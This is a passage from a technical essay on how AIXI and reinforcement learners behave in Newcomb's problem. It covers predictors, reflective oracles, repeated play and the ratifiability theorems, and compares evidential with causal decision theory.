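This looks circular, because AIXI's choice might depend on what it thinks the predictor has forecast, and the forecast depends on AIXI's choice. Some games are circular in this way. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other. If the first player chooses heads, the second foresees this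 and chooses tails, so the first should have chosen tails, and no pair of choices is stable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this sort of regress to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, in which Vizzini tries to find the poisoned cup by guessing what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

Newcomb's problem avoids this regress as long as the contents of the boxes are fixed. Two-boxing then pays more whatever AIXI expects to find in them, so the predictor can work out AIXI's choice without considering what AIXI believes about the prediction.

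The premise about the weights is harder to defend, because AIXI's weights depend on what it has learned about the predictor, including how the predictor reasons. Suppose the predictor assumes that fixed-contents programs dominate, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. An AIXI that discovers this reasoning will learn that the box is empty whatever it does, which makes the assumption true. If the predictor instead assumes that action-dependent programs hold more than 0.1% of the weight, it forecasts one-boxing and fills the box. But an AIXI that discovers this will learn that the box is full whatever it does, so it will take both boxes and the forecast will be wrong.

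A forecast that AIXI will two-box can therefore remain correct after AIXI discovers the reasoning behind it, unlike a forecast of one-boxing reached by such an argument. The argument for the two-boxing forecast is sound if AIXI understands the predictor. Otherwise it is uncertain, because an AIXI that knows only the predictor's record might give enough weight to action-dependent programs to take one box, which it would find empty. To rule this out, the predictor has to know AIXI's history and universal machine well enough to compare program lengths to within about ten bits.

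### When the agent simulates the predictor

Decision theorists call the case in which the player can run the predictor *agent simulates predictor*. For AIXI it goes as follows:

1. The predictor reads a description of AIXI, reasons about it for a limited time and makes a forecast.
2. AIXI has learned the predictor's procedure and knows what information the predictor had. Nearly all of AIXI's weight is on programs that contain both.
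3. These programs run the procedure and get the same forecast whichever action AIXI feeds in. AIXI therefore treats the contents of the box as known.
4. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, so AIXI takes both boxes.
5. The predictor can work out step 4 without running AIXI, because the result is the same for both forecasts. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
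6. AIXI runs the predictor, learns that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

(Programs that override the forecast when AIXI's turn comes must hold less than 0.1% of the weight, or AIXI would one-box after all.)

The forecast is correct, AIXI simulates it correctly, and two-boxing is the better action once the box is empty. But an agent too weak to run the predictor might take one box because of the predictor's record. A predictor that foresaw this would have given that agent $1,000,000, so AIXI loses $999,000 by having the computing power to simulate the predictor.

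An agent that deliberates over time might avoid this problem by deciding to one-box before it runs the predictor, if the predictor could see it do so. AIXI cannot do this within a single decision, because its formula has no early stage at which it could commit and no way to ignore what its programs output.

A real contradiction appears if the agent runs the predictor in order to do the opposite. The table compares AIXI with such a contrarian.

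| Forecast | Opaque box | What AIXI does | What the contrarian does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Full | Two-boxes and gets $1,001,000 | Two-boxes and gets $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | Empty | Two-boxes and gets $1,000 | One-boxes and gets $0 |

Both forecasts are wrong about the contrarian, because it runs the predictor and does the opposite of whatever it forecasts. If the predictor simulates the contrarian, the contrarian runs the predictor, which simulates the contrarian again, and neither program finishes. So no computable predictor can be right about every agent that can run it. AIXI is less of a problem for the predictor, because it contradicts only a forecast of one-boxing. If the forecast is two-boxing, AIXI has no reason to contradict it, since one-boxing would mean giving up $1,000.

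Giving both sides a halting oracle does not help. Fallenstein and colleagues explain that a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary machines but cannot, in general, predict another machine that also has the oracle.

One could object that an agent that knows the prediction no longer faces Newcomb's problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists conditions for a genuine case. The player may know something about the predictor's method but not the prediction itself, and nothing the player knows should change the probability that the prediction is correct, given either choice. An AIXI that has computed a prediction of two-boxing violates both conditions, because it knows the prediction and knows that it is right if AIXI two-boxes and wrong if AIXI one-boxes.

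Once the player knows what the boxes contain, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so evidential and causal decision theory (CDT) agree. AIXI's two-boxing in this case is therefore weak evidence that it follows CDT in Newcomb's problem proper. But if understanding a computable predictor takes AIXI out of Newcomb's problem, as this objection implies, AIXI can face the problem only while it doesn't know how the predictor works, or when the predictor is too powerful for it to simulate.

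### Bounded versions and stronger predictors

A predictor with enough time can run AIXItl, the bounded version of AIXI. Hutter designed AIXItl to choose among decision programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per choice. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. AIXItl accepts a program only if it has found a proof that the program never overestimates, and it follows the accepted program with the highest estimate. After a one-time search for proofs, each choice takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps.

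This number is finite, but with *t* at a million steps and *l* at 100 bits, one choice takes about 10^36 steps, or some 40 billion years on a computer that does 10^18 steps a second. A thought experiment can still assume a predictor with more time than AIXItl, which can run it, see which boxes it takes and fill the opaque one accordingly. AIXItl's accepted programs may not have enough steps to run the predictor in return. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard studies a related game in which agents try to predict each other, and finds that it is an arms race in computing resources. His result covers agents with enormous resources, and his software experiments gave some evidence that it also holds for agents with more modest resources.

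Making the agent predictable does not make it one-box. AIXItl's estimates refer to the same weighted environment programs as AIXI's, and those programs still take the action as an input. If a program proposes two-boxing, the visible $1,000 supports its estimate. A program that proposes one-boxing needs a proof that enough of the weight belongs to environment programs that pay the million. AIXItl could easily two-box and be correctly predicted to do so.

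The bounds may also impair learning. *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a forum post, describes a game in which the agent sees a random-looking 512-bit string and presses one of two buttons, one of which pays $1. The agent then sees a 256-bit string that a standard cryptographic function turns into the first one. A child would soon press the paying button every time. But a program that reproduces the whole history must either invert the cryptographic function, which takes far too long, or store another 256 bits for every round, which soon exceeds any bound on length. This is a serious problem for an agent that bounds its environment programs, but it is less clear that it defeats Hutter's definition, which bounds the decision programs. A predictor too complex for the agent to simulate could cause similar trouble if the agent has to account for the predictor's workings before it can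 learn that one-boxers get rich.

Neal argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. With present-day technology, a predictor that relies on statistical patterns among people could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, but he holds that a player should take both. He argues that predicting people almost perfectly would require simulating their thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, players cannot tell whether they are the real participant or the simulated one, whose choice causes the box to be filled or left empty. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box, as EDT does.

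If a player thinks there is an even chance of being the simulation, and cares about the real participant's winnings, they expect one-boxing to gain $1,000,000 half the time and lose $1,000 the other half, for an average gain of $499,500. Neal adds that if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, choosing at random may be best, because a small enough chance of two-boxing will hardly ever change the majority among the simulations and will sometimes win the extra $1,000.

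Neal's standard players are human, and his argument applies only partly to AIXI. A computable predictor cannot simulate AIXI, so it must rely on its record or on general reasoning, which is closer to the case in which Neal recommends two boxes. A powerful predictor can simulate AIXItl, but Neal's case for one-boxing requires a player who wants the real participant to be paid. AIXItl maximises the reward in its own percepts, and a simulated AIXItl receives whatever reward the simulation gives it, not the money that the real AIXItl finds in the box.

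### Reflective oracles

Another repair keeps the agents equally powerful and changes what they can ask about each other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano define a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. Given a machine *M* that outputs 0 or 1 and a probability *p*, the oracle *O* answers as follows:

$$O(M,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }P(M=1)>p\\ 0 & \text{if }P(M=1)<p\\ \text{0 or 1, possibly at random} & \text{if }P(M=1)=p\end{cases}$$

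The last line removes the contradiction. A machine could ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers 1, the machine always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. If the oracle answers 1 half the time, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the definition allows a random answer.

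This machine is the contrarian from Newcomb's problem, with 1 standing for two-boxing. The oracle removes the contradiction, but its answers to separate calls are independent, so a predictor that makes its own call predicts the contrarian correctly only half the time. One-boxing has the higher evidential value only if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

An ordinary reward-maximiser gives the oracle no reason to randomise here. Fallenstein and colleagues build a causal decision theorist that compares two actions by asking the oracle about a coin. The coin comes up 1 with a probability of one half plus half the difference in expected utility between action 1 and action 0. If $1,001,000 counts as a utility of 1, two-boxing's advantage of $1,000 is worth about 0.001, and the coin comes up 1 with a probability of about 0.5005. The oracle must answer 1, so the agent two-boxes. A predictor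 that asks the same oracle about the agent learns this and leaves the box empty. (This application to Newcomb's problem is a calculation from their definitions, not one of their examples.)

The result depends on what the agent varies when it imagines a different action. A causal agent changes its own output but keeps the predictor's forecast fixed. If a designer made it change the forecast too, one-boxing would be worth $999,000 more, so the coin would almost always come up 0 and the agent would one-box. The oracle lets the agent and the predictor reason about each other, but it doesn't determine which of these two ways the agent uses to score an action.

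Reflective oracles also allow a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include other agents like itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) defines the class of environments that machines with a reflective oracle can compute, and a universal mixture over that class. This reflective AIXI may be easier to approximate than the original. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), there is a limit-computable reflective oracle, so a randomised algorithm can approximate reflective AIXI, improving its guesses for as long as it runs.

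The newer definition in Kusum (2026), *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, also covers machines that may never produce an output. The oracle divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1, so the total is always one. This changes the effect of environment programs that loop forever when AIXI's action does not match their stored prediction. In ordinary AIXI, a missing percept counts as zero reward. Under the newer definition, the oracle supplies a percept, and if the machine would never have output anything, the definition leaves open which one. The payoff for contradicting the prediction then depends on which reflective oracle the agent has.

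That dependence is one drawback of the repair. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that their agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play, and the agents have no part in that choice. The other drawback, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, is that agents based on reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power, just as AIXI does, and must know all the consequences of their own beliefs.

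## What repeated play teaches

So far AIXI has faced the boxes only once. In repeated play, it sees after each round what the opaque box held. Some agents that learn from rewards will then soon take one box when facing some predictors. People who discuss AIXI often claim that any such agent will, because one-boxers get rich, but it depends on whether the predictor foresees the action itself or only the probability of each action, and on whether the agent ever tries one-boxing.

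### A predictor that foresees each action

A predictor might forecast every action and be right 99% of the time, whichever action the player takes. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) points out that most versions of Newcomb's problem have a predictor of this kind, and that such a version is an ordinary *Markov decision process*. This is the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. The repeated game has one state and two actions, so it is a *bandit problem*, in which the player keeps choosing between options, called arms, whose average payouts it doesn't know. Here one-boxing pays $990,000 on average and two-boxing pays $11,000.

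A very simple learner can handle repeated play. It keeps a running average of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. It records only its actions and rewards, not their causes, so it makes no difference that the predictor filled the box first. Its averages estimate the expected reward given each action, which is the quantity EDT uses, so the learner comes to favor the same action as EDT without having a theory of choice.

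Even this learner has to keep experimenting. Suppose it tries each action once and from then on always takes the action with the higher average. There is a 1% chance that the forecast is wrong on its only trial of one-boxing, which then pays nothing. Two-boxing never pays less than $1,000, so its average stays above zero and the learner takes both boxes forever. A learner that picks an action at random in one round out of ten would soon try one box again and get the million.

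The predictor also has to foresee the experiments. If the learner tosses a coin to decide when to experiment and the predictor cannot foresee the result, the box's contents depend on what the learner usually does rather than on what it does in that round, which changes what the experiments measure.

### A predictor that knows only the odds

Bell and colleagues concentrate on this second kind of predictor because they find it more realistic for artificial agents. A program can at least act pseudo-randomly, but anyone with its source code may be able to work out its action probabilities. They define a *Newcomblike decision process* as a Markov decision process in which the next state and the reward may depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its action. A policy here gives a probability for each action in each state.

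The main example is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers let it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers do not know which style the car has chosen that day, so they treat it the same either way. The experiment might well favour careful driving, since fewer accidents can outweigh slower trips. But once thousands of such cars are on the road and people know that they are timid, other drivers cut them off, and the trips take much longer than the experiment suggested. The daily experiment measured the effect of an action while the car's reputation stayed the same, rather than the effect of a policy.

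In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. Let *p* be the probability with which the agent one-boxes. The predictor knows *p* and fills the opaque box with probability *p*, so one-boxing pays 10 or 0 and two-boxing pays 15 or 5. The expected rewards are

$$q(\text{one})=10p,\qquad q(\text{two})=15p+5(1-p)=5+10p$$

and the policy as a whole earns

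$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p$$

| Chance of one-boxing | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing in every row, but the more often the agent two-boxes, the less it earns overall. The best policy is always to one-box. (With the usual sums, the policy earns $1,000 + $999,000*p*, and the pattern is the same.)

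### Why a learner cannot settle on the best policy

Bell and colleagues study learners that are *value-based* and *model-free*. Each one stores an estimate of the future reward for every action in every state, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects the estimates from experience. It does not model how its environment works. Q-learning and SARSA, two of the most widely used methods, work this way.

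Suppose such a learner has settled on one-boxing but still experiments now and then. The predictor expects one-boxing, so the learner gets 15 whenever it tries two-boxing. Its estimate for two-boxing rises towards 15, while its estimate for one-boxing stays at 10. The learner then starts to prefer two-boxing, so one-boxing is not stable. If it has settled on two-boxing, it gets 0 instead of the usual 5 whenever it tries one-boxing, so it has no reason to change.

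The general result uses an idea from philosophical decision theory. A policy is *ratifiable* if the actions it chooses are still the best ones once it is given that the agent follows that policy. In this game, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, at least in the states that the learner keeps visiting. Their theorem has two conditions:

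- The learner becomes greedy in the limit, so that the chance of its taking an action with a clearly lower estimate goes to zero.
- Its estimates become accurate in the limit. If the policy settles down, the estimates approach the true values under that policy, including the values of actions that the policy no longer takes.

They show that Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition if they try every action infinitely often, update their estimates at suitable rates, and face payoffs that change continuously with the policy. The theorem therefore covers most well-designed learners of this type, so those learners cannot converge to the best policy in the game above.

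If the learner eventually stops experimenting, only a weaker result holds. Its estimates are accurate only for actions it keeps taking, and the theorem requires only that all the actions in its final policy be equally good. A policy that always takes the same action trivially meets this requirement, so a learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough can one-box forever. In this game, it earns more than a learner that keeps experimenting.

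The stronger theorem concerns convergence, and a learner that keeps experimenting can do well without converging. One example is a learner that averages all its past rewards for each action and experiments less and less often. When its average for one-boxing is about 10 and its average for two-boxing is just below that, an experiment with two-boxing earns 15 and lifts the two-boxing average above 10, so the learner switches. The predictor now expects two-boxing, so two-boxing earns only 5, its average falls back, and the learner returns to one-boxing. The learner two-boxes about twice for every experiment, so as the experiments become rare, it one-boxes in nearly every round. A learner that started out as a two-boxer would earn nothing from its experiments with one-boxing and would stay a two-boxer.

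This example is a calculation from the payoffs, not a reported simulation. It fits another theorem by Bell and colleagues. If a learner of this kind takes two actions in fixed proportions in the long run, always taking one must earn as much as always taking the other. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so the learner cannot settle into a fixed mix of the two. It can only one-box nearly always, two-box nearly always, or drift without any stable frequency.

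Bell and colleagues simulated related games. In one, Death goes to the city where he expects to find the player, and the best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to flee to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They tested learners that chose partly at random and became less random over time, with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds for each rate of change. The learners reliably found the best policy if their randomness faded slowly enough. The learners kept cycling in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss counts ten times as much as a win and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never settle but have not proved it.

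### What carries over to AIXI

These theorems do not apply directly to AIXI, because AIXI plans with a model of its environment and Bell and colleagues leave model-based learners to future work. AIXI also never needs to randomise, because one of its actions always has the highest value or ties for it.

The second difference matters more. If an agent never randomises, its chance of one-boxing in any given round is either 0 or 1, so a predictor that knows this chance also knows what the agent will do. (No computer could predict AIXI this way.) AIXI therefore gets 10 if it one-boxes and 5 if it two-boxes, and never gets the payoffs of 15 and 0 that drive the learners away from one-boxing. For AIXI, the second kind of predictor is a perfect version of the first kind, and AIXI's record will show that one-boxing pays better, provided AIXI has one-boxed at least once.

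The idea of ratifiability carries over in a modified form. AIXI keeps a policy only while its own estimates do not favour departing from it. A model-free learner estimates the value of an action it seldom takes by trying it, so the estimate will become accurate if it keeps experimenting. AIXI gets that estimate from its environment programs, which can match everything it has seen and still be wrong about the action it has not tried.

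*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the theorems of Bell and colleagues as a reason to build agents that evaluate policies more directly. AIXI searches over policies but does not evaluate them this directly, because the programs it uses to model its environment still receive only its actions. At best, it may learn by trial that one-boxing pays.

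### When a trial is worth its price

Suppose AIXI begins by taking both boxes, as it would in a single play if action-dependent programs held less than 0.1% of the weight. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty every time. A short program that always predicts an empty box fits this record perfectly, and so does a program that predicts a full box if AIXI one-boxes and an empty box if it two-boxes. The two programs make the same predictions as long as AIXI two-boxes, so their relative weights never change, and AIXI learns nothing about one-boxing even after a million rounds.

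AIXI can still decide to try one box, and it treats the trial as an investment. Let the action-dependent programs have 2 to the power −*k* times the weight of the always-empty ones, and let *N* be the number of rounds left, counting the present one. If the box is always empty, the trial loses $1,000. If the contents depend on the action, AIXI gains $999,000 in this round and in every later one. Ignoring other programs and treating later rewards as equal to present ones, the trial is worthwhile when

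$$999{,}000\,N\cdot 2^{-k}>1{,}000,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad N>\frac{2^{k}}{999}$$

| Extra bits, *k* | Rounds needed | Time at one round a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 minute |
| 10 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 1,050 | 17.5 hours |
| 30 | 1,074,817 | 2 years |
| 40 | 1.1 billion | 2,100 years |

These figures come from arithmetic on the payoffs, not from a published result. The first row shows a single play. Repetition helps a great deal. At 20 bits, AIXI two-boxes in a single play but tries one box if it expects to play for a day. At 30 bits, it must expect about a million rounds to try one box. Ten more bits multiply the required number of rounds by about a thousand.

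If a trial of one-boxing is not worth its cost in the first round, waiting will not make it worthwhile, because *k* stays the same and *N* falls while AIXI two-boxes. Only evidence from elsewhere can change this, for example if AIXI sees other players one-box and get rich.

Discounting makes AIXI less willing to experiment. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, all future rounds together are worth at most 100 rounds at full value, however many there are. A trial is then worthwhile only for *k* up to 16. An AIXI that discounts this way and starts at 17 bits will always take both boxes, even if it is immortal.

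A successful trial may also fail to convince AIXI that the contents depend on its action. Suppose AIXI one-boxes once, in some round out of a million, and finds the money. This rules out "always empty" but not "empty except in that round" or "full from that round on". Each of these needs about 20 bits to specify the round, so at *k* = 30 they still outweigh the action-dependent programs by about 1,000 to 1. But further trials are now cheap. If AIXI switches between one-boxing and two-boxing and the contents follow its choice each time, the fixed-contents programs have to specify the round of every change, which the action-dependent programs don't need to do. Two unrelated rounds take about 40 bits to specify, which is enough to put the action-dependent programs ahead.

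AIXI's experiments may be less informative than those of a learner that decides when to experiment by tossing a coin. Randomly chosen rounds have no short description, so a program that fixes the contents in advance has to store them in full. AIXI's formula determines when it experiments, and since a trial is worth most at the start, it may well experiment in round 1. A program needs very few bits to encode "full in round 1 and empty afterwards", so AIXI might need more trials than the 20-bit figure suggests.

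If AIXI begins by taking one box, the costs are reversed. It finds the box full every time, which fits both "always full" and "full if AIXI one-boxes". Taking two boxes would gain $1,000 a round if the box is always full, but lose $999,000 once if it is full only when AIXI one-boxes. If AIXI gives the two hypotheses equal weight, the experiment pays only with more than 999 rounds left. AIXI would then two-box once, find the box empty, and return to one-boxing, having ruled out "always full". With fewer rounds left, it would keep one-boxing and never learn what two-boxing pays.

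### AIXI learns the value of its own policy

The two habits illustrate a general theorem about Bayesian agents like AIXI. Leike proves that for any policy π and any true environment μ among the agent's hypotheses,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\to 0$$

with probability one. Here *h*ₜ is the history that the policy has produced by step *t*, ξ is the universal mixture that the agent uses for its forecasts, and *V* is the expected future reward from following π. In words, the agent's estimate of what its policy will earn approaches the truth. Leike stresses that the theorem does not extend to policies the agent does not follow. If it underestimates another policy, it may never follow it and so never discover the mistake.

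A two-boxing AIXI therefore learns that two-boxing pays $1,000 a round, which is correct. It may also believe that one-boxing would pay nothing, and this belief can remain wrong forever. (AIXI's estimate for its own policy is correct even if the predictor is uncomputable and so not among its hypotheses, because "always empty" gives the right forecasts as long as AIXI two-boxes.)

AIXI can also stop experimenting too early. Leike describes a theorem by Laurent Orseau, who calls this the *good enough effect*. In the proof, one action always gives half the maximum reward, while the other leads through a long stretch without reward. A Bayesian agent tries the second action only finitely many times. In another environment, which is identical until the agent gives up, the long stretch starts leading to the maximum reward after that point. The agent never finds out, so from then on it gets only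 half the reward it could. A predictor could produce a similar effect by leaving the box empty for the first 1,000 rounds while it studied AIXI, and only then starting to fill it according to its forecasts. If AIXI had tried one-boxing early and found nothing, it might not try again.

The choice of universal machine can make the problem worse. The dogmatic prior gives weight to an environment where AIXI gets zero reward if it leaves a chosen policy. Leike and Hutter show that this weight stays constant as long as AIXI follows the policy, so experience doesn't weaken the prior's effect.

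Their theorem guarantees obedience only while AIXI expects the policy to earn more than ε, the number that sets how much weight the threat receives. On a scale where $1,001,000 is 1, a two-boxer who always finds an empty box earns about 0.001 a round. The theorem can therefore guarantee two-boxing only if ε is below 0.001, so the threat must have at least 99.9% of the weight. A one-boxer who always finds a full box earns about 0.999 and has more to lose by disobeying, so a little over half of the weight is enough to guarantee one-boxing.

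Because of examples like these, Leike and Hutter conclude that without further assumptions about the universal machine, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed even in every bandit problem. Repeated play against a predictor with fixed accuracy is a bandit problem with two arms, one of which pays 90 times as much as the other. A learner that keeps running averages and sometimes acts at random is sure to find the better arm eventually, but AIXI has no such guarantee, even though it plans perfectly given its own beliefs.

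Agents that consider a narrower range of hypotheses can do better. Leike recounts Hutter's proof that a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally if its planning horizon grows as it ages and it considers only finite-state Markov decision processes in which it can always get from any state to any other. A fixed number of steps is enough to explore such an environment, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the horizon. This agent would learn to one-box against the 99% predictor. If its horizon stays bounded, however, a bad prior can again lock it into the wrong habit. AIXI's hypotheses also include environments with inescapable traps, and an agent that takes these seriously has a reason not to try everything.

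Designers can repair this by adding exploration. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall from the best policy goes to zero in every environment it considers. With action-dependent programs at 30 bits, however, the agent would pick one of them about once in a billion draws, and the theorem gives no bound on how long it has to wait. Such an agent is also no longer AIXI, since it sometimes takes an action that AIXI's formula ranks lower.

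### Is the repeated game still Newcomb's problem?

Even if AIXI learns to one-box, a two-boxer can object that it has learned to solve a different problem. In Neal's description of Newcomb's problem, the predictor examines the participant and may also know the participant's history. When the same player returns, that history includes their earlier choices. Today's choice can then influence tomorrow's prediction, so one-boxing today to improve the chance of a million tomorrow is consistent with CDT.

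The simplest such predictor always predicts that the player will repeat its last action. Suppose it fills the box in the first round and plays 100 rounds. Each time the player one-boxes, it gives up $1,000 now and gains $1,000,000 in the next round. CDT recommends one-boxing for 99 rounds and two-boxing in the last, for a total of $100,001,000. A player who always two-boxes gets $1,100,000. An AIXI with an accurate model of this predictor would play as CDT recommends, so its 99 rounds of one-boxing would be no evidence that it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

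The last round is the informative one because no later prediction depends on it. If AIXI has one-boxed for a long time, "the contents match the previous action" and "the contents match the present action" both fit that stretch perfectly. The first program treats the contents as fixed in the present round, which makes two-boxing the better choice, while the second makes one-boxing better. Their records differ only in rounds where AIXI changed its action, when the first program should have been wrong if the predictor foresaw the change. An AIXI that seldom changed its action has little evidence to separate them, so its final choice depends, as in a single play, on whether programs of the second kind have more than 0.1% of the weight.

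One can also design the repeated game so that no choice influences a later prediction. In one such design, the predictor examines AIXI once, writes down 100 forecasts, and fills and seals 100 opaque boxes before the first round. A causal decision theorist who knows about the seals takes both boxes in all 100 rounds, since this adds $1,000 each time. If the predictor foresees this, the theorist gets $100,000 in total, while a player who one-boxes in every round, and is correctly predicted to do so, gets $100,000,000.

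In this game, the objection about influence no longer applies, but AIXI could still learn to one-box. If it has changed its action often enough and the contents matched each time, a program that computes the contents from the action will be much shorter than one that stores 100 forecasts. AIXI would then one-box even in the last round, when there are no later rounds to gain from. A two-boxer would reply that AIXI has learned something false, because the sealed boxes would have held the same sums if it had acted otherwise. But AIXI never sees what they would have held in that case, so no round will contradict what it has learned.

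## Agents that treat their own action as evidence

AIXI tries out its actions as inputs and never estimates how likely it is to take them. Its choice can therefore be evidence about the opaque box's contents only if an environment program computes those contents from the input. An agent whose model predicts its own actions can also suppose that one fact about itself explains both its choice and the predictor's forecast. Taking one box would then be evidence about that fact and, if the predictor is reliable, evidence that the opaque box is full.

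### A common cause for the choice and the contents

In the causal graph that Everitt and colleagues use, the hidden state *s* is a common cause of the action and the percept. An agent with this model needs P(*a* | *s*), the probability of its own action given the hidden state. AIXI has no such probability. Savage's dualistic theory also lacks one, so one cannot properly state Newcomb's problem in it without first supplying a probability for each outcome given each act.

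In their worked example, the predictor errs with probability ε, and the agent starts out thinking that the box is as likely to be full as empty. If the box is full, the agent one-boxes with probability 1 − ε, and if it is empty, the agent two-boxes with probability 1 − ε. (The contents do not push the agent either way. They stand in for whatever the predictor detected in it.) Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a full box after each action:

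$$P(\text{full}\mid\text{one})=\frac{\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)}{\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)+\tfrac12\varepsilon}=1-\varepsilon,\qquad P(\text{full}\mid\text{two})=\varepsilon$$

The evidential values follow directly:

$$V(\text{one})=1{,}000{,}000\,(1-\varepsilon),\qquad V(\text{two})=1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,\varepsilon$$

One-boxing has the higher value whenever ε is below 0.4995, which is the 50.05% accuracy threshold again. The causal agent assigns probability one half to a full box whichever action it takes, so it values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000 for any ε.

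The causal result depends on the modeller listing the contents as a hidden state. Suppose the modeller instead records only that, with ε at 0.01, the agent finds the money 99% of the time after one-boxing and 1% of the time after two-boxing. Every action and percept has the same probability as before, so the evidential agent's values do not change. But the causal agent no longer has a hidden cause to hold fixed, so intervening on the action gives the same result as conditioning on it. The causal agent therefore values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, and takes one box.

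Everitt and colleagues show that merging the hidden states of any model in this way makes the causal agent agree with the evidential one. They leave open how to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. This helps explain why AIXI is hard to classify. Its programs have no variable marked as hidden, and an action-dependent program makes the same forecasts as a merged model. If AIXI believes such a program, it one-boxes without any evidential reasoning.

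### Decisions with several steps

When an agent acts more than once, it can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues therefore define two evidential value functions and one causal one. Let *h* be the history so far, *a* the next action, *e* the percept that follows and π the policy for the remaining steps of a fixed lifetime:

$$V_{\text{action}}(h,a)=\sum_e P(e\mid h,a)\,\big[u(e)+V_{\text{action}}(h,a,e)\big]$$

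$$V_{\text{policy}}(h,a)=\sum_e P(e\mid h,a,\pi)\,\big[u(e)+V_{\text{policy}}(h,a,e)\big]$$

$$V_{\text{causal}}(h,a)=\sum_e P(e\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))\,\big[u(e)+V_{\text{causal}}(h,a,e)\big]$$

Each function adds the value of the next percept to the value of continuing with the policy. They differ in the belief about the hidden state that the agent uses to predict that percept. The action-evidential agent uses P(*s* | *h*, *a*), the policy-evidential agent uses P(*s* | *h*, *a*, π), and the causal agent uses P(*s* | *h*). Since the history includes earlier actions, even the causal agent treats its past actions as evidence about itself, but not the actions it is still choosing.

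Everitt and colleagues proved that intervening on all future actions gives the same forecast of the next percept as intervening on the next action alone, so there is no separate policy-causal theory. They programmed all three agents and recorded their decisions in five problems.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | One-box | Two-box |
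| With a contract, offered before the prediction, that penalises two-boxing | Refuse, one-box | Refuse, one-box | Sign, one-box |
| With a chance to look into the box | Don't look, one-box | Don't look, one-box | Indifferent to looking, two-box |
| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | See the doctor, don't pet | Don't see the doctor, don't pet | See the doctor, pet |

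When the agents can look inside the opaque box before choosing, both evidential agents decline, even though looking is free. An agent that has seen the money expects $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,001,000 from two-boxing, so it takes both boxes. It also takes both if it sees that the box is empty. Before looking, the action-evidential agent expects $501,000 from looking and then two-boxing, and $990,000 from one-boxing without looking, so it would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box shut. The policy-evidential agent also treats its plan to two-box as evidence that the box is empty, so it expects only $11,000 from looking and then two-boxing. An evidential agent that could simulate the predictor would have the same reason not to run the simulation.

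In the toxoplasmosis problem, an agent that reasons evidentially gets less utility than it could. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. The agent can choose to pet a kitten, which is worth 1, while having the parasite is worth −10. Half of all agents have the parasite. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2, so by Bayes' rule an agent that pets the kitten has an 80% chance of being infected.

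| | Petting | Not petting |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential value | −7 | −2 |
| Causal value | −4 | −5 |

The evidential agent leaves the kitten alone to avoid bad news about its own health. The agent gives up one unit of pleasure and is no healthier for it, since petting doesn't cause the infection.

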